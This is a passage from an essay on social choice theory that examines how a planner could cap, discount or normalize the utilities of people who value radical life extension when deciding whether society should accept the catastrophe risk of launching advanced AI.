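With a ceiling of 100, society's cutoff is almost the same as it would be without any longevists. A ceiling of a million hardly reduces their effect on the cutoff, although it would protect a longevist from the St Petersburg gamble just as well. The decision theorists' arguments therefore give her a reason to have a limit, but no reason for it to be low. Bounding prevents domination only if people's ceilings are similar, and boredom and old age may affect people at different points.

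Even a low ceiling keeps society's cutoff well below the longevists' only if their utilities are suitably scaled. Multiplying all the utilities of the longevists in the first row by 10,000 leaves their choices unchanged but raises society's cutoff from 21% to almost 60%. It can't exceed the longevists' own cutoff of 60%, so the bound still limits how much risk they can impose on others.

A planner might bound society's total utility instead of each person's. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that combining a bounded decision theory with additive values can favour prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people. For example, a thousand people might all slightly prefer the same gamble to a safe option, while a planner for whom larger totals matter less and less chooses the safe option, which violates ex ante Pareto.

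A ceiling on the value of long life also doesn't limit the influence of people who give catastrophe an enormous negative utility. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. People who dread extinction because of the future lives it would prevent also have a good reason to reject a limit, because the number of those lives could keep growing. In the mixed society, where ten such people offset ten longevists who value success at a million, a ceiling of 100 for the longevists alone would lower the cutoff from about 50% to 0.1%.

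## Capping: a ceiling imposed by whoever adds up the values

Under capping, the planner who adds up everyone's utilities counts each person's utility only up to a ceiling, even if that person puts no limit on the value of her own life. With a ceiling of 150, a longevist who values success at 1,400 adds 150 to the total, and so does one who values it at a million.

If the longevist's own utility were bounded at 150, the total would be the same, but she would agree with it. Her cutoff would be 73%, and she would turn down an 80% risk herself. A cap leaves her values unchanged, so she still wants to run any risk up to 97%, but the planner counts her utility as at most 150. Boredom and the St Petersburg gamble may give her reasons to change her values, but they give a planner much less reason to override her if she has thought about them and still wants more years.

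### What a ceiling does to the total

In the society of 1,000 people, the 990 ordinary members value success at 50 each, or 49,500 together, and no ceiling above 50 affects them. If the ten longevists count for 150 each, success has a total of 51,000, compared with 40,000 for the status quo. Society's cutoff is then 11,000 ÷ 51,000, or 21.6%. These are the results for three ceilings, with a second column for a society that has 100 longevists:

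| Ceiling | Society's cutoff with 10 longevists | Society's cutoff with 100 longevists |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 21.6% | 33.3% |
| 500 | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| 1,400 | 37.0% | 78.4% |

Capping works best against very high values. If each of the ten valued success at a million, society's cutoff would be 99.6% without a cap, and a ceiling of 150 would lower it to the same 21.6%. Capping is less effective when longevists are numerous.

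The height of the ceiling can determine the policy. If the risk of catastrophe is 25%, society goes ahead when the ceiling is above about 383 and declines when it is lower. At a 30% risk, the threshold is about 764. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify a ceiling, and the longevists' values can't supply one because they have no upper limit. A planner could therefore choose a ceiling that produces the decision she already wanted.

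A ceiling also has no definite meaning until everyone's utilities are on one scale. Multiplying the longevists' utilities by ten changes none of their choices, but it raises their utility from the status quo to 400 and from success to 14,000. A planner with a ceiling of 150 counts both as 150, and so records no gain to the longevists from success. Society's cutoff then drops to 19.4%, below every member's own cutoff, so the planner would refuse a 19.7% risk that all 1,000 people would accept.

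*Destroying the Utility Monster*, a forum post responding to Nozick's example, proposes keeping everyone's utility between −1 and 1. That range has a floor as well as a ceiling, and a planner probably needs both. In the mixed society of ten longevists and ten people who dread extinction, a ceiling of 150 alone leaves society's cutoff at 0.1%. Adding a floor of −150 raises it to 21%.

### Overruling everybody

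Suppose that all 1,000 people are longevists who value success at 1,400, and that the risk is 80%. Each of them would go ahead, because the expected value is 0.2 × 1,400 = 280, far more than 40. A planner with a ceiling of 150 calculates 0.2 × 150 = 30, which is less than 40, and declines. The planner violates ex ante Pareto by overruling every member of society, even though they all agree about the risk and the decision affects nobody else.

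The problem doesn't depend on these figures. Let S be each person's utility from the status quo, H their utility from success and M the ceiling, with catastrophe at 0 and M somewhere between S and H. Then:

each person's own cutoff = 1 − S ÷ H

planner's cutoff = 1 − S ÷ M

Because M is smaller than H, the planner's cutoff is lower than the one people would choose for themselves. At any risk between the two cutoffs, everyone wants to go ahead and the planner refuses. This happens at risks between 73% and 97% with a ceiling of 150, and between 92% and 97% with a ceiling of 500. The gap closes only when the ceiling is too high to affect anyone.

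A floor can make a planner accept too much risk. If everyone in a society valued catastrophe at −1 million, each person would refuse any risk above 0.001%, but a planner who applied a floor of −150 would accept up to 5% on their behalf. That seems worse than excessive caution.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) describes the social utility that Harsanyi's theorem requires as "affine" in people's own utilities, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. In such a sum, each person's contribution changes at a constant rate as their utility rises. A cap at 150 stops that contribution from rising any further, so a planner who uses this or any other cap must give up at least one of Harsanyi's conditions.

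The conflict can arise even when longevists are a small minority. Suppose a medical treatment is suitable only for the ten longevists, and the other 990 people don't care whether the longevists get it. One version gives 200 more years for certain, and another gives a 99% chance of 1,400 years and a 1% chance of immediate death. Each longevist would take the gamble, which is worth 1,386 to her. But with the cap, the planner values the gamble at 148.5 and the certain 200 years at 150, and so picks the latter. Kowalczyk's version of ex ante Pareto covers this case because it considers only the people affected.

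### Attempts to keep both

The obvious repair is for the planner to use the cap unless everybody prefers the same option. A comment under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers adding such an exception to an AI that breaks the Pareto condition. The commenter finds it hard to deny that this would be an improvement, but points out that the AI would then no longer satisfy expected utility theory. A single dissenter can also disable the exception. In the society of 1,000 longevists, it permits any risk up to 97%. With 999 longevists and one ordinary person, it no longer applies to risks above 20%, so society's cutoff falls to 73%.

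The planner could instead apply the ceiling to each person's expected utility. At an 80% risk, each longevist's expected utility from going ahead is 280. The planner counts this as 150, which is still more than 40, and goes ahead. A planner who caps this way never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers to it. In the society with ten longevists, the cutoff is 22.2%, almost the same as before.

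However, this planner can make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything the plan hadn't already allowed for. Suppose an asteroid has a 90% chance of killing everyone tomorrow, and she must decide today whether, if it misses, to launch an AI that carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Planning to launch gives each longevist an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,400 = 98, which is below the ceiling of 150, so she counts it in full. The total is 4,445 for planning to launch and 4,000 for planning not to, so she plans to launch. If the asteroid then misses, each longevist's expected utility from launching rises to 980, but she counts only 150 of it. The total is now 36,150 for launching and 40,000 for declining, so she cancels the launch. This reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

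A defender of caps could also retreat to the weaker principle of respecting only the preferences people have after uncertainty is resolved, which Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish from those they have before. A planner with a ceiling of 150 agrees with the longevists that success is better than the status quo and the status quo better than catastrophe, and disagrees with them only about gambles. But the AI transition is a gamble, so this principle concedes little to them.

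Mongin and Pivato also stress that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't extend well to the standard framework in economics, in which people hold their own probabilities. This weakens the theorem as an objection to capping in the real world, where people disagree about the risk from AI. Mongin (2016) argues that society need not respect "spurious unanimity", in which people prefer the same option for different reasons. For example, ordinary people might favour a launch because they think the risk is 10%, while longevists favour it because they would accept almost any risk and think it is 60%. If the longevists are right about the risk, the planner has a good reason to stop the launch. But in the society made up only of longevists, people agree on both the risk and the reason for taking it, and the planner still overrules them.

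### Measuring wellbeing instead

The defender might reply that the planner is measuring how well people's lives go rather than their preferences, and she can appeal to Sen's objection to Harsanyi. On this view, a very long life is worth 150 to a longevist, however badly she wants it, and a society of longevists that runs an 80% risk is making a mistake. The planner can then reject ex ante Pareto, because she doesn't think unanimous preferences settle what is good for people.

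This reply is coherent, but it is awkward to apply to the other 990, who would live just as long after success as the longevists. The planner has to explain why 1,400 years are worth 150 to one person and 50 to her neighbour. If she can't, she must credit everyone with 150, and society's cutoff rises from 21.6% to 73%. She would then go ahead at a 50% risk even in a society with no longevists, where nobody would accept more than 20%.

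She might answer that wellbeing depends partly on what people want, so a century somebody longs for does them more good than one they don't care about. That could justify a difference between 50 and 150. But it makes the values depend on preferences again, and she would have to explain why stronger desires stop adding to wellbeing at 150.

### One value for every life

Governments already limit what they count when they weigh lives against money, and one of these limits applies to wealth. Many agencies use a value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the figure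 at $14.2 million for 2025.

Willingness to pay varies with income, age, gender and race, but *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs* explains that governments usually apply the same trade-off to everybody. The justification is fairness, and it means the billionaire's life counts the same as the nurse's, however much more he would pay to stay alive. Because the common value is roughly an average, it raises the value assigned to poor people's lives as well as lowering the value assigned to rich people's, whereas a true ceiling would only lower values. The common value also changes over time, because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. It was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen since.

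Attempts to vary the value by age have gone badly. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave a lower value to people over 65 in one analysis, and the public outcry over this "senior discount" discouraged other agencies from trying it. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test the effect of valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2026) objects that the evidence came from only four surveys and that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday. It also quotes the economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi, who warned that the commission could pick whatever multiple made a regulation look worthwhile. The same objections apply to a planner who counts a longevist's 150th year in full and her 151st not at all, and who can choose where that line falls.

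A single value per life might seem to limit duration too, since a death counts the same whether it costs five years or fifty. For risks that recur every year, it doesn't. In Bostrom's model, success cuts the yearly chance of dying from 2.5% to about 0.07%, and an analyst would credit that reduction again each year. At $14.2 million a life, it is worth about $345,000 per person per year. With a 3% discount rate, all future years together are worth about $11.2 million, while a catastrophe costs $14.2 million. The cutoff is 11.2 ÷ 25.4, or 44%, which is what Bostrom's model gives for a 1,400-year life at the same discount rate. The dollar value cancels out, and only the discounting holds the total down. (People would probably demand far more per unit of risk to accept a large chance of death than a small one, which would lower the cutoff.)

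### One is the most a year can count

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, a scale on which a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Most of the elderly hospital patients in the study Bostrom cites in effect rated their remaining year at 11/12 or higher.

The scale has a maximum of 1, so nobody's healthy year counts for more because they enjoy it more. This rules out a utility monster whose claim rests on intense bliss. It would also rule out life after success being ten times as good as life now. If people's lives today averaged 0.8, success could improve each year by at most a quarter, and the cutoff for an endless life at a 3% discount rate would rise only from 45% to 56%.

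The justification is partly equality and partly convenience. A scale needs a fixed top to compare treatments for different diseases, and most medicine aims only to restore people to health. That reasoning is weaker for a technology that might make life better than healthy life is now. The scale also does not limit duration, so 1,400 years in full health count as 1,400. Without discounting, a planner who used it would reach the same 97% cutoff as the longevists.

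### Discount rates as a cap on duration

The social discount rate is the existing rule closest to a cap on long lives. Governments apply it to future benefits whether or not the recipients are impatient. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes past White House guidance under which US agencies were to use rates of both 3% and 7%. At those rates, an endless life counts as about 33 and 14 years, respectively.

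In Britain, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year and a lower rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health. Both rates fall for benefits more than 30 years away. If the last published rates continued indefinitely, the cutoff for a 1,400-year life would be about 66% at the health rates and 44% at the standard ones. Longevists don't discount, so in a society made up only of them, a planner using the health rates would refuse risks between 66% and 97% that everyone would accept.

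Two percentage points of the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate reflect economic growth, since extra money matters less to richer people. The Treasury leaves this part out when valuing health because an additional year of life doesn't lose value as incomes rise. Another point allows for unpredictable disasters. A planner deciding about AI already includes the chance of catastrophe, so keeping this allowance may count some of the danger twice.

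That leaves 0.5% for impatience, from a plausible range of 0% to 1%. On its own, a 0.5% rate would make an endless life worth 200 years and raise the cutoff to 83%. For any appraisal that runs beyond 50 years, the Treasury asks analysts to repeat the calculation with impatience removed. It cites the Stern Review's conclusion that impatience is not an ethically defensible reason for large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. With no impatience and no allowance for disasters, the discount rate for health would be zero and the ceiling would disappear.

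Small changes in the discount rate noticeably change how much an endless life counts for. When the White House proposed 1.7% in 2023, Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, suggested 2% instead and asked for a strong economic case for whatever rate it chose. Raising the rate from 1.7% to 2% reduces an endless life from 59 discounted years to 50.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends relying less on discounting for distant effects. It proposes a standard rate of 3% and no separate rate for health. Analysts would convert health benefits into money and could let the value of health rise by about 2% a year, which would give much the same results as now. For effects more than 125 years away, it recommends an explicit analysis of welfare instead of a set rate. More than nine tenths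 of a 1,400-year life expectancy falls after that point, so a government following this advice would have to decide directly how much those years are worth.

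## Normalizing: putting everyone's utilities on a common scale

Capping and discounting both limit how much a long life can add to the total, and both can make a planner refuse a risk that everybody would accept. Normalizing avoids such refusals. The planner multiplies all of a person's utilities by one positive number, chosen by the same rule for everyone, and then adds the results across people. This leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. The rule is hard to choose because several reasonable rules give very different results.

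### Rescaling changes only the weights

Each of the ten longevists in the society of 1,000 people values catastrophe at 0, the status quo at 40 and success at 1,400. If the planner divides these numbers by 28, they become 0, 1.43 and 50. A longevist's choices and her 97% cutoff stay the same, but her utility range is now 50, the same as each of the 990 ordinary people's, so she no longer counts 28 times as much.

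Dividing her utilities by 28 has the same effect as giving her a Harsanyi weight of 1/28, so a planner who normalizes still meets all of Harsanyi's conditions, including ex ante Pareto.

Normalizing therefore avoids the problems that capping had in these cases. In a society of only longevists, everybody's scale shrinks by the same factor and the cutoff stays at 97%. If a treatment affects only the ten longevists, their weights are small but nobody else's preferences count against them, so the planner picks the gamble they prefer. She also keeps to her plans. In the asteroid example, once the asteroid has missed, the total (with everyone's range set to 1) is 700 for launching and 792 for declining. Beforehand, both totals are a tenth as large, so she decides against launching from the start.

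### Three pairs of anchors

One way to normalize is to pick two outcomes, called anchors, and stretch or shrink each person's scale until the distance between the anchors is the same for everyone. Catastrophe, the status quo and success give three pairs of anchors. Society's cutoff is the average of individual cutoffs, weighted by each person's utility range, so the effect of a pair on society's cutoff depends on the range it gives to a person whose cutoff is c.

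If the anchors are catastrophe and success, everyone's range is 1, and society's cutoff is the plain average of individual cutoffs. In the example, that average is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 97.1%, or 20.8%. The cutoff stays at 20.8% even if the longevists value success at a million, because their own cutoff can't rise above 100%.

If the anchors are catastrophe and the status quo, the distance between them is (1 − c) × range. Setting this to 1 gives each person a range of 1 ÷ (1 − c), which is 1.25 for an ordinary person, 35 for a longevist, and 25,000 for a longevist who values success at a million. Society's cutoff remains at 37.0%, or 99.6% if longevists value success at a million, because the original example already gave everybody the same 40 units for an ordinary life.

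If the anchors are the status quo and success, the distance between them, c × range, is set to 1, so each person's range is 1 ÷ c. An ordinary person has a range of 5, a longevist has a range of 1.03, and society's cutoff is 20.2%. This rule limits the longevists' influence but gives enormous weight to people with tiny cutoffs. Someone who would refuse any risk above 0.001% has a range of about 100,000.

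A fourth rule uses all three outcomes by giving everyone the same variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. The planner divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the three outcomes count equally, the standard deviation is 21.6 for an ordinary person and 651 for a longevist. After the division, their ranges are almost equal, at 2.31 for the ordinary person and 2.15 for the longevist. Society's cutoff is then 20.7%.

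These are the cutoffs when ten of the 1,000 people are unusual in one of three ways:

| What the planner makes equal | Ten value success at 1,400 | Ten value success at 1 million | Ten value catastrophe at −1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe to status quo | 37.0% | 99.6% | 19.8% |
| Status quo to success | 20.2% | 20.2% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe to success | 20.8% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
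| Variance over the three outcomes | 20.7% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

Only the last two rules limit the influence of both the longevists and the people who dread extinction. Longevists can still prevail under these rules, but only if there are many of them. If everyone's utilities have the same range, longevists must make up about 39% of the population to raise society's cutoff to 50%, compared with 2.2% if the planner adds up the original utilities.

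### Relative utilitarianism

Giving everyone the same range is the oldest of these rules. Economists call it zero-one scaling because the usual version sets a person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named the resulting theory and derived it from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

Arrow showed that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two, not on how strongly they feel. Under this condition, a society deciding between the AI transition and the status quo couldn't distinguish a person who slightly prefers the status quo from one who would do almost anything to keep it. Dhillon and Mertens's main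 change is to remove this restriction, so that society can take the intensity of preferences into account. They prove that the only method that then satisfies their axioms is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them.

Karni and Weymark, who count six earlier derivations of the rule, derive it from Harsanyi's conditions by adding a principle of impartiality. Under this principle, society should be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. The principle seems hard to reject, but it needs a definition of equal strength. Zero-one scaling follows only if everyone's preference for their best outcome over their worst counts as equally strong, which critics of the rule dispute.

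The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the rule needs no appeal to fairness. If a person's welfare is just the satisfaction of their preferences, he argues, then two people who each get the worst outcome on their scale must be equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied. Likewise, two people who each get their best outcome must be equally well off. Anyone who thinks one person in either pair is better off than the other must have a different idea of welfare in mind. The forum post *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* gives an AI-written summary of his article, and Hausman has said he thinks the summary is accurate.

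Hausman meant this mostly as an argument against the theory. He thinks his rule is the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and that its results are often unbelievable, so welfare must be something other than preference satisfaction. For example, his scale runs over everything a person has conceived of, so people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off than people who aren't. A longevist who has thought about living for a million years and a neighbour who hasn't might both live for 1,400 years in equal comfort. The neighbour would score 1, the top of the scale, and the longevist would score about 0.0014.

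In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's article, Weintraub replied that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She also argued that if a theory of welfare must allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, as Hausman assumes, other plausible theories would be ruled out too.

### Equal say and the case for variance

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that zero-one scaling was only one of several rules that treat everybody alike. A planner could instead equalize the distance from each person's worst outcome to their average one. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later raised a similar objection and asked why the planner shouldn't equalize the distance from the average to the best. If the three outcomes count equally in the average, these rules give the society of 1,000 people cutoffs of 21.3% and 20.5%.

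In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord look for a reason to prefer one normalization rule. Most of their article is about how someone unsure which moral theory is true can compare the theories' verdicts, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. Their standard is that a rule should give equally credible theories, or in this case equally entitled people, an "equal say" in the decision.

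That standard counts against both Sen's rule and Sepielli's. Imagine a person whose utilities are 0 for catastrophe, 1,360 for the status quo and 1,400 for success, so that the status quo is as close to success for her as it is to catastrophe for a longevist. She is as reluctant to gamble as the longevist is eager, and it's hard to see why either should count for more. But Sen's rule gives the longevist about 1.9 times as much weight as this person, and Sepielli's rule does the reverse. The equal-range and equal-variance rules give them the same weight.

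Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord then reject equal range because it favours views that sort everything into two categories. They describe Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalization, the lie is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. Even at 1% confidence, that outweighs saving her family, so she must tell the truth.

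The 990 ordinary people are like Sophie's second theory. Range normalization puts their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, with catastrophe at 0, the status quo at 0.8 and success at 1, so most of their range goes to the question of whether they survive.

The main argument for variance is geometrical. A person who was indifferent between all the options would not affect which one had the highest total, so a person's say can be measured by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. Each person's utilities can be drawn as a point in a space with one axis for each option, where the points for completely indifferent people form a line. The straight-line distance from a person's point to this line is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, so by this measure people have an equal say when their variances are equal. Other definitions of distance lead to other rules,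 including equal range, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one.

They support variance normalization with a second argument, based on voting power. They ask how much the outcome improves, by a theory's own standards, when a decision-maker becomes very slightly more confident in that theory. Making this improvement equal across theories again leads to variance normalization. If they count only the chance of changing the decision and ignore how much is at stake, they get a different rule, based on the average difference between pairs of options. They conclude, tentatively at first, that variance normalization is the best of these methods.

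*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by someone who worked on the problem with the three of them, is less optimistic. The author thinks the work failed in one sense, because it found no clearly best method. The post also points out that, apart from letting one person dictate, no normalization that satisfies the Pareto condition is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying.

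Lying would be tempting in the AI decision. Suppose the risk is 30% and everybody's range is 1. A man who would accept a risk of up to 35% gains 0.05 from going ahead. If he claims that he would accept any risk, the planner records a gain of 0.7, 14 times as much. Still, no lie can raise his recorded gain above 0.7, whereas without normalization he could claim a utility of a billion.

### When the list of outcomes grows

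The figures so far assume only three outcomes. Now suppose somebody mentions a fourth, living for a million years. Nobody expects AI to bring this about, and success still means 1,400 years. The ordinary people would value a million years at the same 50. The longevists would value it at 1 million, which becomes the new top of their scale.

To keep everyone's range equal, the planner now has to divide the longevists' utilities by a million instead of 1,400. The status quo is then worth 0.00004 to each of them and success 0.0014. Their weight in the decision about 1,400 years has fallen by a factor of 714, although their feelings about living that long haven't changed. Society's cutoff drops from 20.8% to 20.0%, the same as it would be without the longevists.

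That drop is small only because ten longevists had little influence to lose. In a society of 900 longevists and 100 ordinary people, mentioning the million-year life lowers the cutoff from 89.4% to 21.0%. At a 30% risk, the 900 longevists want to go ahead, but the 100 ordinary people get their way because each now has 714 times the weight of a longevist in this decision. This makes the ordinary people the utility monsters.

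Including a terrible outcome that nobody expects can have the opposite effect. Suppose everyone in the original society agrees that eternal torment would have a utility of −1 million, on the scale where 40 more years are worth 40. Everyone's range is then about a million, so the planner divides everyone's utilities by nearly the same number, and the cutoff returns to the unnormalized 37.0%.

Arrow made this kind of objection long ago. As *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) summarizes it, adding options that alter people's best or worst outcomes may change the ranking of prospects. Supporters of relative utilitarianism accept this and require independence only from intermediate options, such as a 200-year life, which everyone ranks somewhere between the status quo and success. Adding that option doesn't change the range-based weights. But the options that matter most for radical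 life extension are at the extremes, where adding one can change the weights.

The planner might try to avoid the problem by counting only the outcomes at stake in each decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this a narrow method and prove that all such methods can go round in circles. With only two options on the table, each person has a single difference to rescale, so everybody counts equally and the decision becomes a majority vote. Suppose people disagree about when to launch:

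| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never launch | Wait ten years | Launch now |
| 30% | Launch now | Never launch | Wait ten years |
| 30% | Wait ten years | Launch now | Never launch |

Waiting beats launching now, and never launching beats waiting, each by 70% to 30%. But launching now beats never launching by 60% to 40%, so the chosen policy depends on which two options the planner compares last.

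Narrow methods can also make society reject a gamble because it has improved. Suppose half of society are longevists and success brings 1,400 years. With equal ranges the cutoff is 58.6%, so society accepts a 30% risk. Researchers then discover a 1-in-1,000 chance that success would bring a million years instead. This makes the gamble better for the longevists and no worse for anyone else. But it also stretches the longevists' scales to a million years, which lowers the cutoff to 20.2%, so society now rejects the 30% risk. Each decision satisfies ex ante Pareto on its own, and the inconsistency appears only when the two are compared.

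### How likely is a million-year life?

A broad method fixes everybody's scale once and uses it for every decision. It needs a complete list of options and a weight for each. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would take the weights from a person's "fundamental prior", which is roughly how likely each option seems before the person has learned anything about the world. Since people have different priors, the planner would have to choose one prior for everybody.

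Under equal variance, a remote possibility can then have little effect. These are the cutoffs for the society in which half the people are longevists, if the million-year life has the probability shown and the other three outcomes share the rest equally:

| Probability of a million-year life | Cutoff with equal range | Cutoff with equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 58.6% | 57.2% |
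| One in a billion | 20.1% | 57.1% |
| One in a million | 20.1% | 46.0% |
| One in 10,000 | 20.1% | 24.4% |
| One in 100 | 20.1% | 20.5% |

Equal range depends only on the extremes, so the cutoff is the same whether the million-year life is likely or almost impossible. Equal variance does much better when the probability is very small, but it means arguing about tiny probabilities instead of about what to put on the list. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, society goes ahead when the prior gives the million-year life a one-in-a-million chance and declines when it gives a one-in-10,000 chance, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities.

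Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that broad methods are harder to apply. They say they are describing which decision would be correct, not offering a procedure for reaching it. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of moral uncertainty, but a government deciding whether to allow an AI launch needs a procedure.

### Anchoring on familiar lives

The planner could avoid exotic outcomes by choosing anchors that everyone knows something about. Adler (2025) uses income for this in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, a book about how governments should value policies that reduce the risk of death. One of the book's methods measures wellbeing by people's own preferences. Adler represents each set of preferences by a utility function, multiplies the function by one scaling factor and adds another. These factors matter only when comparing lives lived with different preferences.

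In a simulation, Adler gives half of each group in the population a risk aversion of 1 and the other half a risk aversion of 2. He then picks scaling factors that make the two utility functions equal at $1,000 a year and at $1 million a year. This choice has large effects at incomes in between. If $1,000 counts as 0 and $1 million as 1, an income of $40,000 is worth 0.53 to the less risk-averse person and 0.98 to the more risk-averse one. Raising both incomes to $80,000 adds about eight times as much to the first person's wellbeing as to the second's.

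The anchors work reasonably well for this purpose because most incomes lie between them. The equivalent for lifespans might be immediate death and another 100 years of life, but success with AI would lie far outside that interval. To see the effect, suppose the 990 ordinary people value L more years at

50 × (1 − 0.2^(L ÷ 40))

which is 40 for 40 years, 49.1 for 100 years and almost exactly 50 for anything beyond a few centuries. The longevists value every year equally, as before. The lower anchor is always immediate death, and these are society's cutoffs for different upper anchors:

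| Upper anchor | Cutoff if success brings 1,400 years | Cutoff if success brings a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 more years | 37.0% | 99.6% |
| 100 more years | 29.4% | 99.2% |
| 1,400 more years | 20.8% | 90.3% |
| A million more years | 20.0% | 20.8% |

With an upper anchor of 40 or 100 years of life, adding a new outcome, such as a longer life, doesn't change anyone's weight. But ten longevists who expect to live a million years can still impose a 99% risk on everyone else. Only an upper anchor about as long as the life they expect would prevent this, and nobody knows from experience what such a life would be worth.

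Fleurbaey and Zuber go further and use a single familiar income level, the poverty line. At that level, they give everyone the same utility and make an extra dollar worth the same to everyone. They argue that other anchors treat risk-averse people oddly. If the anchors are the worst and best outcomes, the more risk-averse of two people with the same income always counts as better off, although risk aversion seems more like a burden. If the anchors are the worst outcome and the poverty line, a very risk-averse person just below the line can have a weaker claim to extra money than a less risk-averse person just above it.

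The first of these oddities also appears in the AI example. When everyone's utilities have equal ranges, an ordinary person living out a normal lifespan is at 0.8, while a longevist with the same life ahead of her is at 0.03.

Applied to lifespans, Fleurbaey and Zuber's method would give one extra year the same value for everyone who already expects 40. Society's cutoff would then be 27.9% if success brings 1,400 years and 99.0% if it brings a million. The rule gives ordinary people some protection, because it counts each of them as losing about two and a half times as much in a catastrophe as a longevist would, but that isn't enough to offset a gain of a million years. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's own setting, people who dislike risk have a stronger claim to resources below the poverty line and a weaker one above it. With AI, the disputed gains are all far above the 40-year point, where their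 method favours the longevists.

Normalization also affects choices unrelated to AI if the planner uses the same weights everywhere. Suppose a hospital has a drug that gives a dying patient 40 more years. With the million-year life on the list and everyone's range equal, the drug is worth 0.8 for an ordinary patient and 0.00004 for a longevist, so saving one ordinary patient would count as much as saving 20,000 longevists. Anchoring on death and 40 more years would value the two patients equally, but the longevists' preferences would then decide the AI question. No single set of weights gives the two groups equal influence over both decisions.

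### Utilities with no top

Range normalization sets a person's best outcome at 1. But a longevist who values every year equally and sees no limit to how long a life could be has no best outcome. Each lifespan has a finite utility, but a longer one always has more. Hausman accepts that his comparison works only for people whose utilities are bounded, and Fleurbaey and Zuber note the same difficulty for money, since people who always want more of it have no maximum utility.

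A planner could use a curve to fit an unlimited scale into a finite range, for instance by counting n more years as n ÷ (n + 40). The longevist's 40 years would then become 0.5 and her 1,400 years would become 0.97, so the planner would assign her a cutoff of 49% when her own is 97%. This is a gradual form of capping rather than rescaling, and the planner can again refuse a risk that everyone in a society of longevists would accept.

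Equal variance works in some of these cases. If people face a constant 0.07% yearly chance of death, there is no longest possible life, but lifespans have a standard deviation of about 1,400 years, and the planner can divide by that. The method fails when very long lives are likely enough to make the variance infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

Normalizing is harder when somebody's utility from an endless life is infinite. Infinity divided by any finite number is still infinity, so she would still set society's cutoff at 100%. The planner could instead give her a cutoff of 100% and the same range as everyone else, with success at 1 and both the status quo and catastrophe at 0. She would then have almost no effect on the AI decision among eight billion people. But those numbers wrongly imply that she is indifferent between living another 40 years and dying today, and a hospital that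 relied on them would have no reason to save her life.

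## The charge that limits discount sincere values arbitrarily

A longevist may resent what a planner does to her utilities. She has thought carefully about what she wants, she isn't lying, and she would be happy for everyone else to live as long as she does. Yet the planner stops counting at 150, or divides all her numbers by 28. Her complaint has four premises:

- A person's good should count in proportion to its size.
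- Success would do a longevist far more good than it would do most people.
- A ceiling or a smaller weight counts that good for less than its size.
- The planner's only reason for the limit is dislike of the result.

If all four are true, the planner is discounting some people's values arbitrarily. The longevist can admit that the result is alarming. A planner who changes the method whenever it gives an alarming answer might as well not add anything up. (Someone who agrees that her own life has only limited value has nothing to complain about, so the charge concerns capping and normalizing.)

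### Is there a larger good to discount?

A longevist's choices fit utilities of 0, 1.43 and 50 as well as they fit 0, 40 and 1,400, so the choices give no reason to treat the larger numbers as the true ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses proposals for a single powerful AI that would act on humanity's combined preferences. It notes that the usual justifications for combining preferences assume that different people's utilities are comparable, and the charge of arbitrary discounting relies on the same assumption.

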